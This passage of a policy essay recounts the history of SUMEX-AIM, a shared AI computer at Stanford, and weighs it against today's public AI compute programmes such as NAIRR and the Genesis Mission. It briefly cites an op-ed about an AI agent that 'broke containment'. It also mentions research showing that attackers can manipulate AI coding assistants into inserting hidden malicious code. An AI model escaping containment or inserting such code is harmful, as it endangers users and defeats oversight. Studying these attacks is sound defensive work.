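Amarel's group at Rutgers organised yearly workshops where members of the AIM community met in person. Between meetings they used electronic mail and shared files. Lederberg reported that parts of the 1977 grant application went through dozens of drafts in a few weeks as different groups sent in comments.

Feigenbaum also started a handbook to explain the main ideas of AI to students and to scientists in other fields. Students and researchers from several institutions wrote for it. By spring 1982 it had three volumes and about 1,500 pages, according to Stanford University's *Annual Report* for that year.

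EMYCIN was MYCIN without its medical knowledge. It kept the machinery for applying rules, explaining conclusions and adding new knowledge, so another group could supply rules for a different subject. By 1985 Stanford had sent it to 56 sites. Another general tool, AGE, had gone to 35, and MRS, a system for reasoning in logic, to 76. Some of these sites may never have built anything with the software, but Teknowledge based two products on EMYCIN and Texas Instruments based one.

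Rindfleisch lists five companies as spin-offs from SUMEX: Teknowledge, IntelliGenetics, Xidak, Kinetics and Cisco. Cisco, which became one of the world's largest makers of network equipment, used important technology from SUMEX but did not start there. Its founders, Leonard Bosack and Sandy Lerner, ran computers in other parts of Stanford. William Yeager of the SUMEX staff developed much of the software for Stanford's gateways, the machines that passed data between the university's networks. Cisco's early routers used a version of that code, which Stanford licensed to the company in 1987.

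### The biologists who overran it

In early 1980 the MOLGEN team opened a guest account called GENET to molecular biologists around the country. It offered three fairly simple programs for analysing DNA sequences and working out where enzymes cut a piece of DNA. The team barely advertised it, but several hundred people from more than 60 institutions used it. Biologists were starting to produce DNA sequences in quantity, and few had software to analyse them.

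GENET became the largest user of processor time on SUMEX. The staff restricted the service and tried and failed to raise money for more capacity. They closed the account at the end of 1982, with the agreement of a committee set up to represent GENET, and ended all use by spring 1983.

Closing the service was consistent with the rules, because SUMEX existed to help people develop new AI programs and most of the biologists wanted to use finished ones. Still, it was awkward for a public resource to have to close the service with the most users. Peer review had worked for a couple of dozen projects, but the staff admitted that they had no fair way to divide a small amount of computing among hundreds of biologists.

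Academic users could get their own copies of the programs from Stanford, which supplied 21. Companies could turn to IntelliGenetics, which Feigenbaum had founded in 1980 with Douglas Brutlag, Laurence Kedes and Peter Friedland, the researchers behind GENET. IntelliGenetics then won NIH funding to run BIONET, a replacement service for biologists. BIONET opened in the summer of 1984, more than a year after GENET's users had lost access. By 1985 the company had changed its name to IntelliCorp.

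This helped the case for a national shared computer, since NIH was now paying for a second one, closely modelled on the first. But people who had developed a service with public money also owned part of the company that NIH paid to continue it. Feigenbaum was head of SUMEX when it shut GENET down. Few others knew the programs, so NIH may well have had no better candidate, but a funder today would probably want that conflict of interest handled openly.

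### From one computer to many

By the early 1980s, researchers could buy powerful single-user computers, called workstations, that were designed to run LISP. SUMEX bought its first five from Xerox in 1981. The staff had also intended to buy a large VAX computer, but it ran LISP badly in tests. In late 1982 they replaced the old PDP-10 processors with a DEC 2060, which had two to three times the capacity. DEC reduced the price in return for access to Stanford's AI software and expertise, and NIH and ARPA split the remaining cost.

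The plan was now to keep one central machine for people who could not afford workstations and to connect everything else by network. By 1985, nine projects had moved at least partly to other computers, which freed computer time for newer projects, as Stanford had hoped. These moves also made SUMEX less national. The 1985 report acknowledges that the community had shifted towards Stanford's own projects because the groups leaving were from elsewhere.

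The same report calls SUMEX a "great equalizer" that admitted scientists for their ideas and not their location. It also predicts that networks of single-user machines will replace central computers for AI research within about five years. Shortliffe, who had developed MYCIN, formally became head of SUMEX in 1985. By 1988–89 he was reporting on a system in which one VAX mainly stored files for other machines and a gateway linked the local network to a public one.

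NIH's support ended in 1992. Rindfleisch gives the date but no reason, though the original argument for the resource had clearly weakened by then. In 1974, sharing a computer made sense because one fit for AI research cost about $1 million, and hardly any medical research group could afford its own.

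## Do these projects support the case for public AI compute today?

SUMEX-AIM looks like an obvious precedent for public AI compute, meaning computing for AI research that a government pays for and allocates on public criteria. But hardly anyone who argues for public AI compute mentions SUMEX-AIM or DENDRAL.

The omission is most surprising at Stanford, where two publications from the Institute for Human-Centered AI don't mention that the university once ran a national AI computer with government money. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) calls for more government-funded computing. Its history begins with the founding of Stanford's AI Lab in 1963 and jumps to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, in 2012. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the institute's directors, makes a similar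 case using examples such as ImageNet, an open collection of labelled images.

Other advocates choose more famous examples. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. Suresh Garimella, who chairs an advisory subcommittee on the Genesis Mission, cites Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the national laboratories in the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026). King discusses DENDRAL and credits it with themes that remain central to AI for science, including searching large spaces of hypotheses and combining data with background knowledge. But King's account is a history of machine discovery and doesn't address who should pay for computers. The National Research Council's 1999 history comes closer to that question, since it covers DENDRAL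 and argues that public investment in AI was worthwhile.

Advocates may prefer to cite ancestors of today's neural networks rather than a program built on hand-written rules. Whatever the reason, anyone who wants to use the analogy has to build it from the historical record.

### Public AI compute in late 2026

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is making it a permanent programme, according to Government Executive (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources by September 2026. US researchers and educators apply through a portal and pay nothing.

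Donors provide much of what they receive. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. The chip maker NVIDIA pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Some donors also chose the research subject. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate-related projects, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects.

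In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR Operations Center with its counterpart in Texas. The centre will run the portal, coordinate the suppliers and train users. It cannot spend the award on research or on buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August NSF had announced a separate $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs.

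The Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since November 2025, is larger and more directed. It aims to connect supercomputers, laboratory facilities, AI systems and datasets, and apply them to a list of national scientific challenges. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects.

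Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that expires on 11 December.

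| | SUMEX-AIM | NAIRR | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | NIH and Stanford, with outside committees | NSF, with agencies and donors | Department of Energy, with about 15 agencies |
| Who gets access | Medical AI projects at Stanford and elsewhere | US researchers, educators and students | Selected project teams |
| Criteria | Scientific merit, relevance to AI, load on the machine | Applications through a portal; some donors specify subjects | Competitive applications tied to national challenges |
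| Price to users | Free | Free | Awards fund the projects |
| Staff | Four posts in the start-up budget | Operations centre in San Diego and Texas, plus partners' staff | National laboratories, universities and companies |
| Purpose | New AI programs for medicine; a research community | Wider access to AI research and training | Faster science, energy and security research |
| Duration | 1973–1992 | Pilot from 2024; five-year operations award from 2026 | From 2025; its director calls it "decade-long" |

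Companies spend far more than this. Klyman and colleagues noted that in 2024 Princeton announced it would buy 300 of NVIDIA's H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. The spending gap has since widened. In 2023 an official task force drew up a full-scale version of NAIRR that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on computing in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, or $433 million roughly every four days.

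### What carries over from the 1970s

The history most strongly supports patient public funding. NIH paid for SUMEX-AIM for almost two decades, and in its early years few of the programs on it had any prospect of a market. Jenn Gustetic, a former NASA research manager, argues in Haddad (2026), *Funding the future*, that companies leave such work unfunded because investors will accept the risk that a product won't sell but are much less willing to pay to find out whether a technology works at all.

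The claim that industry neglects AI research is harder to argue today, but companies undersupply research that outsiders can check and build on. The directors of Stanford HAI complain that Google DeepMind holds back some papers for six months and no longer publishes technical details of its leading models. NAIRR supports some of this more open research. One example in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Another is work at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, where researchers found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code.

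INTERNIST and GENET also illustrate the case for shared access. Researchers in Pittsburgh developed INTERNIST on a computer in California, and GENET drew biologists from across the country. Talent was evidently more widely spread than suitable computers. NAIRR has users in all 50 states, which is encouraging, but that doesn't show how many of them would have found computing elsewhere.

The argument that scientific problems improve AI needs qualification. Working on chemistry led the DENDRAL group to separate rules from code, a design that other fields adopted. But computer time alone would not have produced that design, which took chemists and programmers years of close collaboration. Public money can also help by paying for data. Haddad gives the example of the Protein Data Bank, a government-backed collection that began in 1971. Researchers took about 50 years to determine roughly 200,000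 protein structures by experiment. Google DeepMind then trained a model that helped produce more than 200 million predicted structures in about a year. Here too, a scientific problem led to an advance in AI, but a company did the computing, using publicly funded data.

### Has computing become too expensive?

In 1974 NIH paid $800,000, roughly $5 million in today's money, for the kind of computer that leading AI groups used. A one-gigawatt AI data centre now costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The entire $1.2 billion request for Genesis would cover about 3% of that. This gap in cost is the biggest difference between the two periods, so SUMEX-AIM does not support the case for a public laboratory that trains models to rival those of the largest companies.

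Plenty of useful research needs far less compute. Klyman and colleagues report that academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, so a few hundred would greatly expand what most groups can attempt. They also cite Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, which offers academics more than 10,000 H100s. Its budget is tiny compared with a big company's, but a machine of that size is still far beyond most universities' means. SUMEX-AIM likewise gave medical researchers who could not afford a PDP-10 the use of one.

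### Does the market already provide it?

Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the historical case for public projects holds only where companies saw no profit. The US government has been a transformative innovator in such cases, he says, as with the Moon landing. AI, by contrast, is already a feature of profitable products. Lockwood was responding to a 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which called for the government to provide its own cloud infrastructure, data and models.

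Lockwood's most persuasive objection is that the government cannot simply buy AI expertise, because specialists also want a clear mission and capable colleagues, and companies pay much more. Klyman and colleagues put average pay at $113,000 for a US computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. Lockwood adds that a parallel system to train frontier models would be very expensive even for a government. He also asks what would happen to it when Congress failed to pass a budget, since a private data centre loses a lot of money if its chips sit idle for a few days.

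Tan and colleagues answer the market argument by saying that "Access is not governance." A company can change its prices, withdraw a model or refuse to let outsiders inspect it, so cheap access today doesn't guarantee access on the same terms next year. They respond to the charge that governments are inefficient and prone to capture by special interests by arguing that well-run public institutions exist and that public AI can also fund nonprofits or international partnerships. Their answer on markets is good, but their answer on government shows that public projects can succeed without explaining how such a project would hire people at a third of the going rate.

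SUMEX-AIM helps the case for public AI compute because it was closer to what Lockwood favors than to what he criticizes. He praises NSF and the Department of Energy for paying universities and contractors to run national computers that companies build. NIH likewise paid Stanford to run a computer that DEC built and researchers reached over Tymnet. So a market for computers existed in 1974 too, but it did not provide free computer time to researchers whom a committee had judged on merit, and it still does not. NAIRR's donors give some time away, but they can set the terms.

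### Who gained from the host's share?

Stanford's medical school was entitled to as much of SUMEX-AIM as the rest of the country combined, and by 1985 the balance had moved further towards Stanford. Taxpayers elsewhere could reasonably have questioned whether it was a national resource. Stanford's large share had some justification, because its researchers wrote software that others used, such as EMYCIN, and kept experienced people near the machine. But a written national quota would protect distant users better than the host's goodwill.

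The same worry arises today. *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, supports a federal resource but criticises a proposed Californian one because it would favour the state's own institutions and encourage other states to compete for scarce chips. NSF's regional hubs will have to deal with both problems.

### Did it back the wrong kind of AI?

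A critic could say that NIH spent two decades supporting a dead end. Expert systems worked within their rules but failed badly outside them, as DENDRAL did on unfamiliar families of molecules, and the wider AI field later turned to systems that learn from data.

A shared computer doesn't commit its owner to one method the way a single large project does. SUMEX-AIM also ran models of human memory and tools for analysing DNA, and some of its most valuable products, including the networking code that Cisco used, had nothing to do with expert systems. But the people who chose its projects came mostly from the same small field, and a committee of insiders may be slow to notice that its favourite approach is no longer productive. NAIRR's hardware gives it at least some protection against depending on one approach, since its partners include Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, which make alternatives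 to NVIDIA's chips.

### Are these just the successes?

People remember DENDRAL, GPS, the internet and Hubble because they worked, so adding more famous examples cannot answer the objection that these precedents were selected for their success. Haddad includes a less flattering case, a radio setup program that the US Army issued to helicopter crews in 2009. It opened to a blank screen with a menu of 17 numbered actions, apparently because the cheapest acceptable bidder had worked through a list of 17 requirements.

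SUMEX-AIM is better evidence than DENDRAL because NIH admitted a couple of dozen projects before anyone knew how they would turn out. The results were mixed, and even MYCIN, the best known, never reached routine use. This is a respectable record for research, but it comes from one well-connected facility. A fair estimate of the return on public computing would also need to include facilities that are rarely written about.

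### Should a public body own machines or buy access?

Ball supports the NAIRR pilot's use of commercial clouds but eventually wants a publicly owned one, because he argues that renting from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft costs significantly more than owning in the long run. Falling prices complicate his argument. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, but even a 5-fold annual fall would reduce the cost to $40,000 in two years.

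These figures measure the price of a result, which depends only partly on chips, so they are weaker evidence against buying a computer than they seem. Better models and competition between sellers also lower that price. If better chips account for a 1.5-fold improvement out of the 13-fold total, the other factors account for almost 9-fold, and an owner gets some of that too by running newer open models on the old machine. Researchers also rarely want to repeat last year's work at a lower price. Anthropic's computing bill has risen about fourfold a year while prices have fallen sharply.

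How long a machine stays useful matters more. If it costs P to buy, lasts L years and costs M a year to run, then its annual cost is

P/L + M

and owning is cheaper when renting the same amount of computing would cost more than this. SUMEX-AIM's first PDP-10 processor lasted about eight years. For the $38 billion data centre, which costs $0.9 billion a year to run, an eight-year life would mean an annual cost of about $5.7 billion. A four-year life would mean $10.4 billion. The real difference would be smaller, because buildings and power equipment outlast the chips, but Epoch AI attributes 60% of the total cost of ownership to servers. Most of the money is also spent whether or not anyone uses the machine, so ownership suits steady demand. SUMEX-AIM easily passed that test, since it was full at peak hours within months.

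Stanford reduced the risk by buying hardware in stages. By the staff's estimates, the upgrades planned up to 1977 cost less than a third of the hardware money but provided nearly two-thirds of the capacity, partly because the first purchase made the later ones possible. Much of the work later moved to workstations.

Something similar is happening with AI models. At the end of 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A public body has little reason to buy a large cluster for work that researchers will soon be able to do at their desks. It has to rent access to the leading commercial models anyway, because their developers don't sell copies. Short contracts would let it benefit as prices fall.

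Owning machines makes more sense for work that commercial access doesn't allow. Researchers who want to study or alter a model's internal workings need a copy of the model and a machine to run it on, and the National Deep Inference Fabric uses a university supercomputer for this. Confidential medical records are another good reason to have a machine under public control. A sensible programme would own enough machines for this steady work, add more in stages and rent the rest. NAIRR already uses public supercomputers and commercial clouds, but its new operations centre cannot buy machines. If donors stopped contributing, NAIRR would still have a portal and trained staff but much less computing to offer.
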